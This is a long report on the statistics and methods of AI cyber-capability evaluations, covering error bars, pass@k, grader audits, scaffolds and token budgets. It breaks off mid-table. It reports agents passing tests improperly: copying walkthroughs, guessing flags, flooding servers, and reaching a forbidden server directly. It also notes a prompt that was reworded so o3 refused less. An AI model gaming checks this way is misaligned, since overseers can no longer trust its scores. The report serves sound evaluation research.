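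Existing corrections help only partly. Miller recommends standard errors that allow for groups of related questions, and on one reading-comprehension test these were three times as large as the ordinary ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that these standard errors are also unreliable on small sets of questions. Qiu takes ρ from earlier results and uses it to widen the interval, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for average scores in single runs. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 runs succeeded, coverage was still as low as 76%. The Illinois and Anthropic headline figures also treat a problem as solved if any run succeeded.

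McNemar's test has the same weakness. If the newer model succeeds where the older one fails on nine flaws in one Firefox component, and does so for the same reason each time, the nine results are closer to one independent observation than to nine. The test then supports a claim about flaws in that component, but gives much weaker support for one about hacking ability in general.

### Flaws that nobody could have drawn

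Confidence intervals do not correct for how researchers chose the tasks. Miller assumes that the evaluator drew the questions at random from a vast unseen population. Nobody has defined such a population for the exploitation studies, so GPT-4's interval of 60% to 98% applies, at best, to other open-source vulnerabilities of the period that Fang and colleagues could have reproduced.

Suppose, for example, that half of all candidate flaws were left out because they were hard to set up, and that GPT-4 would have exploited 40% of those. Its success rate across all candidates would then be about 63%, near the bottom of the interval. If the researchers had gathered 1,500 flaws in the same way and again found a success rate of 87%, the interval would shrink to between 85% and 88% and exclude the true rate. A larger sample makes the estimate look more precise without correcting the selection error,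 which is a reason not to prefer a big benchmark to a small one on size alone.

### What a hierarchical model adds

AISI's answer to small and uneven data is HiBayES, a statistical method and software package that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe as usable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Suppose an evaluator has 20 tasks, four from each of five programs, and runs an agent five times on each. The analysis would go roughly like this:

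1. The evaluator writes down the levels of the data: runs belong to tasks, and tasks belong to programs.
2. Each run gets its own chance of success. It depends on the agent's general ability, plus or minus an adjustment for the program and another for the task.
3. The evaluator assumes that the five program adjustments come from one bell curve and estimates its width from the results. If the agent solved none of the four tasks in one program but half of those elsewhere, the model puts its ability on that program somewhere in between. The more data a program has, the closer its estimate stays to its own record. Statisticians call this partial pooling.
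4. Starting from stated initial assumptions, called priors, a computer searches for the combinations of ability and adjustments that fit the results. The output is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and the priors are right.

Luettgau and colleagues applied HiBayES to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES estimates overall performance as midway between the two scores, with an interval wide enough to span both.

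The method can also allow for agents whose results vary more between runs than coin tosses would. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial model predicts, especially with agents. AISI's *HiBayES*, a short account of the same work, reports that a model that allows for extra variation fitted results from a general agent benchmark better than the plain binomial model did. Binomial intervals on repeated runs of an offensive test are therefore probably too narrow.

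*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. The comparison comes from the developers of the HiBayES package. Stability also doesn't show that estimates are accurate, since a strong prior keeps them steady even when they are wrong. With 18 flaws from one browser, a hierarchical model's estimate of how much browsers differ from other software depends entirely on its prior. The model also cannot recover discarded flaws.

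Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as performing equally if one model's interval lies inside the other's, a rule that is risky on small samples. Two models that each solved eight of 15 tasks would count as equal because their intervals would be identical, at roughly 30% to 75%. But those results would also fit true success rates of 40% and 65%. To show that two models are equal, an evaluator needs a narrow interval, close to zero, for the difference between their success rates.

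### A ranking decided by less than one task

In spring 2026 AISI published scores for its expert-level tasks, the hardest of four tiers in a suite of 95 single hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 gives AISI's error bars for the GPT models. In single attempts, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 points, and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, plus or minus 19.2. Within five attempts, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert tasks, plus or minus 12.9, and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, plus or minus 19.8. The five-attempt figures match 19 and 15 solved tasks out of 21, with margins from the normal approximation, which puts GPT-5.5's upper limit above 103%. The exact interval for 19 of 21 is 70% to 99%.

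If the published ranking uses the same 21 tasks, GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead over Mythos Preview equals about three-fifths of one task. All four averages are also consistent with five runs on each of the 21 tasks. If that is how they were produced, GPT-5.5 had three more successful runs out of 105 than Mythos Preview.

A proper paired comparison would need task-by-task results, but Miller's formulas give a good idea of how it would come out. Suppose Mythos Preview's margin of error is about as large as the 15.9 points for GPT-5.5. If the two models' results on each task were uncorrelated, the margin on the difference would be about 22 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 16. A gap of 2.8 points would exceed the margin only if the correlation were above 0.98, meaning that the two models succeeded and failed on almost exactly the same tasks. According to OpenAI, AISI judged GPT-5.5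 the strongest model overall on its single tasks, but within the margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the gap at expert level is also within the margin of error.

The two models' scores also changed between reports by more than the gap between them. Before its release, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7%, second among the models AISI had tested. In April, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported 73% for Mythos Preview, which is higher than GPT-5.5's later score of 71.4%. Different model versions, different test settings or chance could explain the changes.

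Even the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is less certain than it looks. GPT-5.5 solved 19 tasks within five attempts and GPT-5.4 solved 15, and with those counts McNemar's test cannot give a p-value below 0.125. The gap of nearly 23 points between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is better supported. Its margin of error is about 18 points if Opus 4.7's own margin is similar to GPT-5.4's and the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.5.

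## How success is counted: repeated attempts and grading

GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of AISI's expert tasks in single attempts and 90.5% within five attempts, a difference due only to the counting rule. Scores also depend on what the evaluators accept as a success, and audits since 2025 have found that graders often accept invalid solutions and sometimes reject valid ones.

### One run, any run, every run

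Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single run, averaged over runs if the evaluators repeat the test. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k runs. The share it solves in all k runs measures its reliability. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving each task and the runs are independent, its pass@1 is 40%, its pass@5 is 92%, and it solves only 1% of tasks in all five runs.

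Running each task exactly k times gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, because one lucky run turns an unsolved task into a solved one. The standard remedy comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI's paper on an early programming model. Evaluators run each task n times, where n is at least k, count the successes c, and compute

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

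Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k runs picked at random from the n all failed. With two successes in five runs, the estimate of pass@3 for that task is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Putting the observed success rate of 40% into 1 − (1 − p)³ gives 78% instead. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average.

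"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" ran each problem 200 times to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for k up to 100. The Illinois studies ran each task five times and reported pass@5. When the number of runs equals k, the formula returns 1 if any run succeeded and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't reduce the noise.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula also assumes the attempts are independent draws from the model. In a hacking test, that requires resetting the target and giving the agent no memory of earlier runs. The self-rewriting scaffold that Fan and colleagues tested on CVE-Bench deliberately breaks this assumption by learning from each failure, so its 45% success rate within 16 runs isn't a pass@16 in the usual sense.

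### From 40% to 87%

In the April 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 succeeded in 30 of 75 runs (40%), but with five runs per flaw it exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once. If it had had a 40% chance on every flaw in every run, five runs per flaw would have exploited 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of the flaws on average, which is about 14 of the 15.

Uneven difficulty lowers pass@5. In the extreme case, GPT-4 would always exploit six of the flaws and never the other nine. Its single-run and five-run rates would then both be 40%, because extra attempts only help on tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. A true single-run rate of 40% is therefore compatible with a pass@5 anywhere between 40% and 92%, and converting one into the other requires task-by-task results.

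| Test | Single runs | Within five, if all tasks were equally hard | Within five, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, mock websites | 43% | 94% | 73% |
| GPT-4, one-day flaws with descriptions | 40% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4 agent team, hidden flaws | 18% | 63% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's expert tasks | 67% | 99.6% | 90.5% |

GPT-4 had a slightly higher single-run success rate on the mock websites than on the one-day flaws, but within five runs it solved 11 of the 15 website tasks, compared with 13 one-day tasks. Its successes on the websites were concentrated in fewer tasks. If all 15 website tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved 11 or fewer only about 1% of the time. The one-day result is much more consistent with equal difficulty, under which GPT-4 would have solved 13 or fewer tasks about a third of the time.

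The jump from 40% to 87% is roughly what repeated attempts produce when an agent can complete most tasks, but only some of the time. GPT-4 exploited nearly all of the flaws at least once, and on those 13 it succeeded in an average of 2.3 runs out of five.

### Whether one success is enough

The case for pass@k is that an attacker may need only one success. This argument is most convincing for exploit development, because the attacker can run the agent against a private copy of the software, where nobody sees the failures, and then use the finished exploit on every target that has not installed the fix. If runs are cheap, a low success rate per run offers little protection.

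Repeated attempts were fairly cheap even in 2024. Fang and colleagues put the average cost at $3.52 per run, which at a 40% success rate comes to $8.80 per successful run. They compared this with $25 for half an hour of a human expert's time. But the $8.80 figure counts repeat successes on the same flaw, which are worth nothing to an attacker who already has the exploit. All 75 runs cost about $264 and exploited 13 different flaws, which comes to about $20 per flaw.

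An attacker who could recognise success would pay for fewer attempts by stopping at the first that worked. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k attempts. An attacker trying to steal a file doesn't need an oracle, because having the file shows that the attempt worked. In other cases, someone has to sort real exploits from imagined ones. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that agents tend to produce false positives when they have no clear sign of success.

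Failed attempts are riskier against a live network, because defenders may notice them. If half of the failed attempts by the agent with a 40% chance per run get it noticed and shut out for good, its chance of succeeding within five attempts drops from 92% to 57%. The single-run rate is therefore usually the better guide for intrusions. This is true even for a criminal group that doesn't care which company it breaks into, because the number of victims depends on how often one attempt at one company works.

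### Ten runs on one network

Repeated runs on AISI's two best-known cyber ranges can look like a larger sample than they are. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected internal database. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

In April 2026, AISI reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. No model had solved it before. The same version never completed Cooling Tower. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

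The rise from three solves to six could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test suits this comparison because the two sets of runs are separate. If the nine successes among the 20 runs were divided at random between the two versions, the split would be at least as uneven as six to three 37% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have a good chance of telling them apart. The Cooling Tower result, three solves against none, is a little stronger, but its p-value is still 0.21 if the early version also had ten runs there.

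More runs would settle that question, but only for these networks. AISI had only two at the time and left them out of its trend estimates because there were so few. The newer Mythos Preview solved the first network in 60% of runs and the second in 30%. A thousand runs on each would estimate both rates to within about three percentage points, but would not make its success rate on a third network any less uncertain.

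One genuine success is enough to show that a model can attack a given kind of network, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how often the model would succeed. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, and it finished one of ten runs. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%.

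### Counting steps instead of solves

Solve counts also discard information, because a model that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first. AISI therefore also counts the steps completed in each run. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, none of which finished The Last Ones, so a solve count would have given them all zero. At an equal token budget, however, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

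*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which gives partial credit on capture-the-flag tasks, similarly finds that many agents get through the early reconnaissance and then fail at stages that need longer planning or an unusual idea.

Steps are unequal, however. The best run in AISI's seven-model comparison completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%, but those steps made up only about 43% of the time AISI estimated a human expert would need for all 32. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the same range by nine milestones, which gives trivial steps less weight, but the milestones are also unequal.

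The steps also come in a fixed order, so a model that gets stuck on one may never be tested on the later ones. The early Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower, so AISI warned against reading the failure as weakness at attacking industrial equipment. Because reaching later steps depends on passing earlier ones, 32 steps in one run are not 32 independent tasks.

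Averages can also hide how often a model finishes. The early Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones, but three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Kimi K3's average of step 17 is close to Opus 4.6's 16 completed steps, yet Kimi K3 finished the range once and Opus 4.6 never did. Readers can see these differences directly when evaluators publish the result of each run.

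### Who decides that a run succeeded

Fang and colleagues judged by hand whether GPT-4 had exploited each flaw. A person reading the record of a run can notice that an agent reached the right result by the wrong route, but reading is slow and two readers may disagree. Benchmarks with hundreds of tasks rely on programs that check for a flag, a crash or a change on the target. These checks are fast and consistent, but they pass any run that meets their literal condition, even by the wrong route.

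Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the intended skill. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including Cybench. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

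They then repaired CVE-Bench, which had both kinds of fault even though Zhu and colleagues had supplied a working reference exploit for every task. For one type of database attack, the grader searched the database's log for a command that makes the database pause. The command could appear in the log even if the database never ran it, so agents could pass without carrying out the attack. In another type of task, the agent had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The researchers became suspicious when GPT-4o kept succeeding at a hard task of this type, and they found that agents were contacting the server themselves over the test's internal network.

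Zhu and colleagues report that the database check inflated performance by 32.5%, which they describe as an absolute difference, and that closing the network shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. According to *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang), the database repair changed nine of the 40 tasks and the network repair changed three. Those repairs could lower a full-benchmark score by at most 22.5 and 7.5 percentage points, respectively. The published figures must therefore refer to a smaller group of tasks or include chance differences between runs, and subtracting them from an old CVE-Bench score would overcorrect it.

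Scores from the old version are still a problem. The repaired version came out in 2025, but Fan and colleagues list a February 2026 OpenAI report in which GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on version 1.0, using 34 of the 40 tasks. Version 1.0 also counted a failed login as a success in two tasks.

### What the audits found

In late 2025 CAISI searched its own logs for runs that had passed improperly. On its private 15-task version of CVE-Bench, at least five models had produced the required effect without using the intended flaw. GPT-4o, for example, took a server offline by flooding it with data. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 getting the answer from online walkthroughs and one of o3 doing the same. Improper passes were fairly rare on most benchmarks, but attempts at them were common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

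Whether it was an error to count flooding as a success depends on what the score is meant to show. Someone who wants a website offline won't care how it happened, but flooding takes little skill, and the test was supposed to measure exploitation of a particular flaw. The models had also broken no clear rule. CAISI has since told them that they must use the described vulnerability and that other routes count as failures. Counting a copied walkthrough as a success is harder to defend, because no walkthrough exists for a target that nobody has yet broken into.

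A later and much larger audit, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, August 2026), analysed 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag challenges. Language models labelled each action, and the researchers traced where the flag first appeared and whether an attack had preceded it. Of 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% followed an attack the agent had carried out, 10.9% came from valid reasoning without an observable attack, and 16.2% had neither kind of support. On Cybench, the unsupported share was 31%.

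Most of the unsupported flags (151) were exposed in the test environment, while only 17 came from memory or outside lookup. Counting only flags that followed an attack lowered each model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points and changed the ranking. That rule is too strict because it also excludes valid reasoning. The labels are also imperfect. Security researchers who rechecked a sample of 92 disagreed with about one in eight of the verdicts that no exploit had taken place.

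The same fault can raise or lower a score. In one of the cases, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target of a Cybench web challenge because the network address did not work. It found the organisers' solution online and submitted the flag, which inflated its score. An agent that followed the rules would have failed a task it had no chance to attempt.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, measured errors in both directions on the CyberGym benchmark. CyberGym compares old and repaired versions of a program, which may differ by several repairs, so an agent can pass by triggering the wrong flaw. In one run of the model GLM-5.3 over all 1,507 tasks, 1,286 inputs passed, for a score of 85.3%. Ding and Wu judged that 89 of these had hit a different flaw and lacked the evidence to decide on another ten. Without those 99 passes, the score falls to 78.8%.

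They also found 20 inputs that triggered the right flaw but were marked as failures because the supposedly repaired version crashed too. Counting these as successes gives a score of 80.1%. The task materials were inconsistent in 338 cases, and in 217 tasks the repaired version appeared to keep some or all of the original flaw. On such tasks, a correct answer may be marked wrong. With faults of this size, a difference of two or three points between models that both score above 80% may come more from the grader than from the models.

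A language model made many of the audit's judgements about which flaw an input had hit, and nobody has independently checked them. The audit also covers a single run of one model, so it can't show whether the errors it found favour some models over others. The 89 wrong inputs still triggered real flaws, so they are some evidence that an agent can find flaws.

Grading errors can also give capable models very low scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight sets of cybersecurity questions, which test knowledge and analysis and involve no hacking. One set stopped recording a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins with reasoning, so the grader received an empty answer. Fixing this and allowing enough room for the reasoning raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

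### Checking the passes

Reading every run by hand is impractical on a large benchmark, and simple filters are not a substitute. Milner and colleagues tried one that searched for suspicious keywords in the command that revealed the flag. It triggered on 28.2% of the flags backed by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it did not distinguish between them. CAISI has several language models review each record, and people check the records the models single out. The models became much more reliable reviewers once CAISI gave them the intended solution. CAISI also cautions that spot checks can miss shortcuts because shortcuts are infrequent.

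Occasional grading errors matter more when agents get many attempts. If a grader wrongly passes one failed run in 20, an agent with no ability would score 5% on single runs, 23% when allowed five attempts and 56% when allowed 16. A pass@k figure therefore needs stricter grading than a single-run figure.

In *CyberBinGym* (2026), a set of exploitation tasks without source code, a program checks the flag, and then people read the run to confirm that the agent got it by exploiting the target. They reject runs that used direct access to the test environment or a command feature that the target already offered. This review removes false successes, but recovering correct answers like the 20 that CyberGym rejected would require reading failed runs as well.

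## Scaffolds, tools and computing budgets

Even with flawless grading, a score depends on the scaffold, tools and computing budget as well as the model. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the skill or that the evaluators gave it a poor setup.

### One agent or a team

In April 2024 Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 with an agent of only 91 lines of code. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with their team of planner, manager and specialists because a single agent had trouble switching to another kind of attack once it had started on one. The manager passes one specialist's findings to the next, and most specialists have a few documents about their own type of flaw.

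The researchers compared the full team with the single agent and with versions of the team that lacked one part. They report percentages and ratios, which, with five runs on each of 14 flaws, correspond to roughly these counts:

| GPT-4 setup | Successful runs out of 70 | Flaws exploited out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 13 | 6 |
| Team without documents | 6 | 5 |
| Team with one generic agent in place of the specialists | 6 | 3 |
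| Specialists called at random, without the hierarchy | 1 | 1 |
| Single agent | 3 | 3 |

Removing the hierarchy cut single-run success 13-fold, from thirteen successful runs to one. One more success without the hierarchy would have halved that ratio. Even if all 140 runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 2 to more than 500. The hierarchy probably helped, but these results don't show by how much. Removing either the documents or the specialists cut single-run success by a factor of 2.1. The same calculation gives an interval from about 0.8 to 7 for each, so either change may have made no difference.

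The 13-fold figure also exaggerates what a team adds to a plain agent, because specialists called at random did worse than the single agent. The random calls may themselves have done harm. The full team did 4.3 times as well as the single agent, and some of that advantage may come from extra attempts. Zhu and colleagues describe one run in which the team called three specialists three times each, and all nine attempts counted as one run. The attempts were cheap, though. A team run cost $4.39 on average, compared with $3.52 for the single agent in the April 2024 study. Giving the single agent a description of each flaw helped more than the team did, raising its total from about three flaws to about 11.

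Comparing scaffolds on equal budgets helps to show whether one is better or just uses more computing. *AgentXploit* (2026) makes this comparison between OpenAI's Codex and its own scaffold, which looks for flaws in the software of AI agents. Codex scored 38.4% under its original token cap and 46.3% under the same cap as AgentXploit, which scored 59.3%. The larger cap closed about 8 points of the 21-point gap. The remaining 13 points may partly reflect tuning, since developers usually know how to get the best out of their own scaffold.

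### A newer model in an older scaffold

Zhu and colleagues also ran their team of agents with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. The team did no better than it had with GPT-4. Within five runs, o3 exploited 36% of the flaws, one flaw fewer than GPT-4. It succeeded in 16% of single runs, compared with 18% for GPT-4. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the supplied documents without adapting them to the target website.

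The documents that seemed to help GPT-4 may therefore have hindered o3. Zhu and colleagues do not report how o3 did without them. A difference of one flaw in 14 could also hide a real gain or loss, so the result is weak evidence of o3's hacking ability and of how it would do in a scaffold built for it.

The wording of the prompt also affects scores because it can change how often a model refuses. A refusal counts as a failure even though it doesn't show that the model lacks skill. The open model Llama 3.1, which exploited nothing, refused 31% of the time. After the researchers reworded the start of the prompt for o3, its refusal rate fell to 2.9%.

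### Incalmo

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured a much larger effect with a toolkit called Incalmo. The model decides in general terms what to do next, and Incalmo turns that decision into exact commands. Anthropic reports tests of six models on ten simulated networks, most with 25 to 50 machines. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, no model completed an attack, and the best result was Claude 3.5 Sonnet stealing a single file.

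The difference between nine networks and one is unlikely to be due to luck. McNemar's test gives a p-value between 0.008 and 0.02, depending on whether the network with the stolen file was among the nine. But the toolkit carried out the exploitation step automatically, and its developers had built some of its tools with these scenarios in mind. The tests show what the models could do once someone else had supplied the technical skill, on networks with known vulnerabilities and no active defences. An attacker would have to add new tools to threaten real networks.

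Newer models depend on the toolkit less. Anthropic later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, with only standard tools, on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five runs, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had needed the Incalmo toolkit to succeed at all. Without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in that test. For at least one network, the result with the toolkit gave early warning of what a later model would do without it. An evaluator who had tested models only without the toolkit would have seen them fail and then suddenly succeed.

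By 2026 the choice of model could outweigh other factors. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which tested attacking agents on three families of simulated networks, identifies model capability as the dominant factor. Claude Opus 4.6 far outperformed the other models on all three.

### What a larger budget buys

A token is a word or a fragment of one, and a token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one run. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its cyber ranges by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. On the range called The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with the smaller budget and about 16 with the larger one. Raising the budget takes money but no technical skill from the person running the agent.

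The high-budget results rest on few runs. AISI ran each model five to ten times at 100 million tokens, except the oldest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it tested only up to 10 million. Its results therefore cannot show whether those two would also have gained from a larger budget.

Single tasks show the same pattern. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models released in November 2025 gained more from high budgets than earlier models did. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

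AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled human longer. It needs thousands for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Token caps have an especially large effect on estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a stated probability. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is less reliable because it is probably longer than any task the models attempted. The longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours when AISI described the suite in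 May 2026.

### Rerunning only the failures

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar jump in a study using 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon at 50% success rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, adds that Lyptus got the higher figure by rerunning the tasks the model had failed.

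Rerunning only the failed tasks with a larger token budget can inflate a model's score if the evaluators start those runs afresh. If they instead resume each failed run where it stopped, they lose nothing by skipping the successes, because a run that succeeded within two million tokens would also have succeeded within ten million. A fresh start gives the model a second chance at every task it failed and lets it keep every success, including the lucky ones. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each of 100 tasks and extra tokens make no difference. It solves about 50 tasks at first, and a fresh run at the other 50 adds about 25 more. Its score rises to about 75% even though the larger budget didn't help.

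Comparisons with other models are distorted even more. At two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 both had horizons of roughly three hours. Comparing GPT-5.3 Codex's new figure of 10.5 hours with the old one for Opus 4.6 makes GPT-5.3 Codex look more than three times as capable, but Opus 4.6 got neither the second chance nor the larger budget.

As a control, Lyptus could have rerun the same failures at two million tokens to see how many the model solved by luck. Evaluators can also rerun every task, as *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) did when it raised the time limit for Anthropic's Mythos 5 from two hours to 16 on a whole set of code-breaking tasks. Successes in the first tier rose from 42 to 47 of 49. AISI gives each run the full budget and records how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded, so the scores for small and large budgets come from the same runs. AISI's results suggest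 that part of the Lyptus jump is real, but without a control nobody can say how much.

### Varying one setting at a time

In January 2026 an international network of government AI institutes published *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of how much such settings matter. Teams from Britain, the European Union and Australia tested two open models, labelled Model E and Model F, on the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier capture-the-flag tasks from the InterCode set. Each model had ten runs per task, 2.5 million tokens per run, and tools for running shell commands and Python code. The teams then changed one setting at a time.

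Most of the changes made little difference. Agents solved almost no extra tasks when their token budget was doubled. Two prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning lowered Model E's InterCode score from 67.5% to about 62%, and Model F's from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. Neither the prompts nor the removal of a tool had a significant effect in the hierarchical analysis with AISI's HiBayES. Removing a tool was a mild test, however, because Python and the command line stayed installed and the agents found other ways to reach them, using many more tokens.

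When the teams raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 on InterCode, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions and its score fell by 39%. Model F was much less sensitive to temperature. (The exercise's closing summary swaps the two models.) The choice of benchmark affected scores more than any setting did, since both models solved over half of InterCode but only about a tenth of Cybench.

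AISI helped to run this exercise, yet its own tests found large gains from bigger budgets, probably because the models differed. AISI writes that, until recently, extra budget rarely changed results because many models soon got stuck. Model E seems to have been one of these. It used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the budget barely helped, and in 55% of its runs it restated nearly the same plan from one step to the next. A model that runs out of tokens would therefore not necessarily do better with more. Model F often had tokens left because it gave up in about 40% of its failed runs.

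### What a failure can show

A genuine success proves a model can do a task with the help it had. A failure could mean the model lacks the ability, but it could also come from a refusal, a short budget, an unsuitable scaffold or a broken test. Seah and colleagues searched the failed InterCode runs for signs of faults such as missing files and timeouts, and found them in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. One task's instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten runs to fail. The agents could have worked around many of these faults, so the environment probably caused a smaller share of the failures than these percentages suggest.

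Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model did well on individual techniques but could not combine them reliably in a full attack. Irregular cautions that finding the model's upper limit may require other scaffolds.

Evaluators can make a failure more informative by ruling out explanations other than a lack of ability. They can raise the computing budget until the score stops rising, try more than one scaffold, confirm that every task can be solved in the environment as built, and check failed runs for refusals. Even a plateau in the score is not conclusive. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that time limits, step limits and poor handling of long histories can all produce a plateau that a better setup would remove.

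### A fixed setup or the strongest one

AISI estimates trends using a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It accepts that this understates what the models can do, because it allows AISI to compare models released at different times and to measure the best ones. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. A modest setup is also cheap to repeat and gives some idea of what a poorly funded attacker could achieve.

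The same limit affects some models more than others. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a set of long software security tasks, gave every agent 90 minutes per task. Closed models ran out of time on 23.3% of tasks and open models on 4.6%, so a longer limit would probably have helped the closed models more. A low token cap also tends to understate the newest models' abilities most. According to AISI, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million, and older models gained less.

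Evaluators testing whether a model is dangerous have good reason to use the strongest setup they can build, because attackers can choose their own scaffold and spend what they like. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. But the strongest setup is a poor basis for ranking models, because it changes whenever someone writes a better tool. If evaluators spend weeks tuning one model and an afternoon on another, the scores also partly measure their effort. Tools built around a particular test, like some of Incalmo's, can also raise a score without making the model more dangerous elsewhere.

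AISI now tests models at several computing budgets and argues that evaluators should publish the full curve of scores against budget. Readers can then compare two models at the same budget, and the top of the curve gives a lower bound on what a well-funded attacker could get from the model. An evaluator who can run only one setup has to choose it to suit the purpose of the evaluation. A modest setup is enough to compare a model with its predecessor, but a low score on it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

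## What the agent was told, and the dispute over the 2024 result

Evaluators also decide how much to tell an agent about its target. In the April 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 flaws when given their descriptions and only one without them. The agent could also search the web, and a critic argued that it had probably found ready-made exploits there. The researchers did not release the records that would show whether it had.

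### From a bare target to a finished exploit

An agent may start with only the address of its target, with a working exploit that someone else wrote, or with something in between. How much it is told determines which part of the work it has to do itself.

| What the agent has | What it still has to do | Tests at this level |
|---|---|---|
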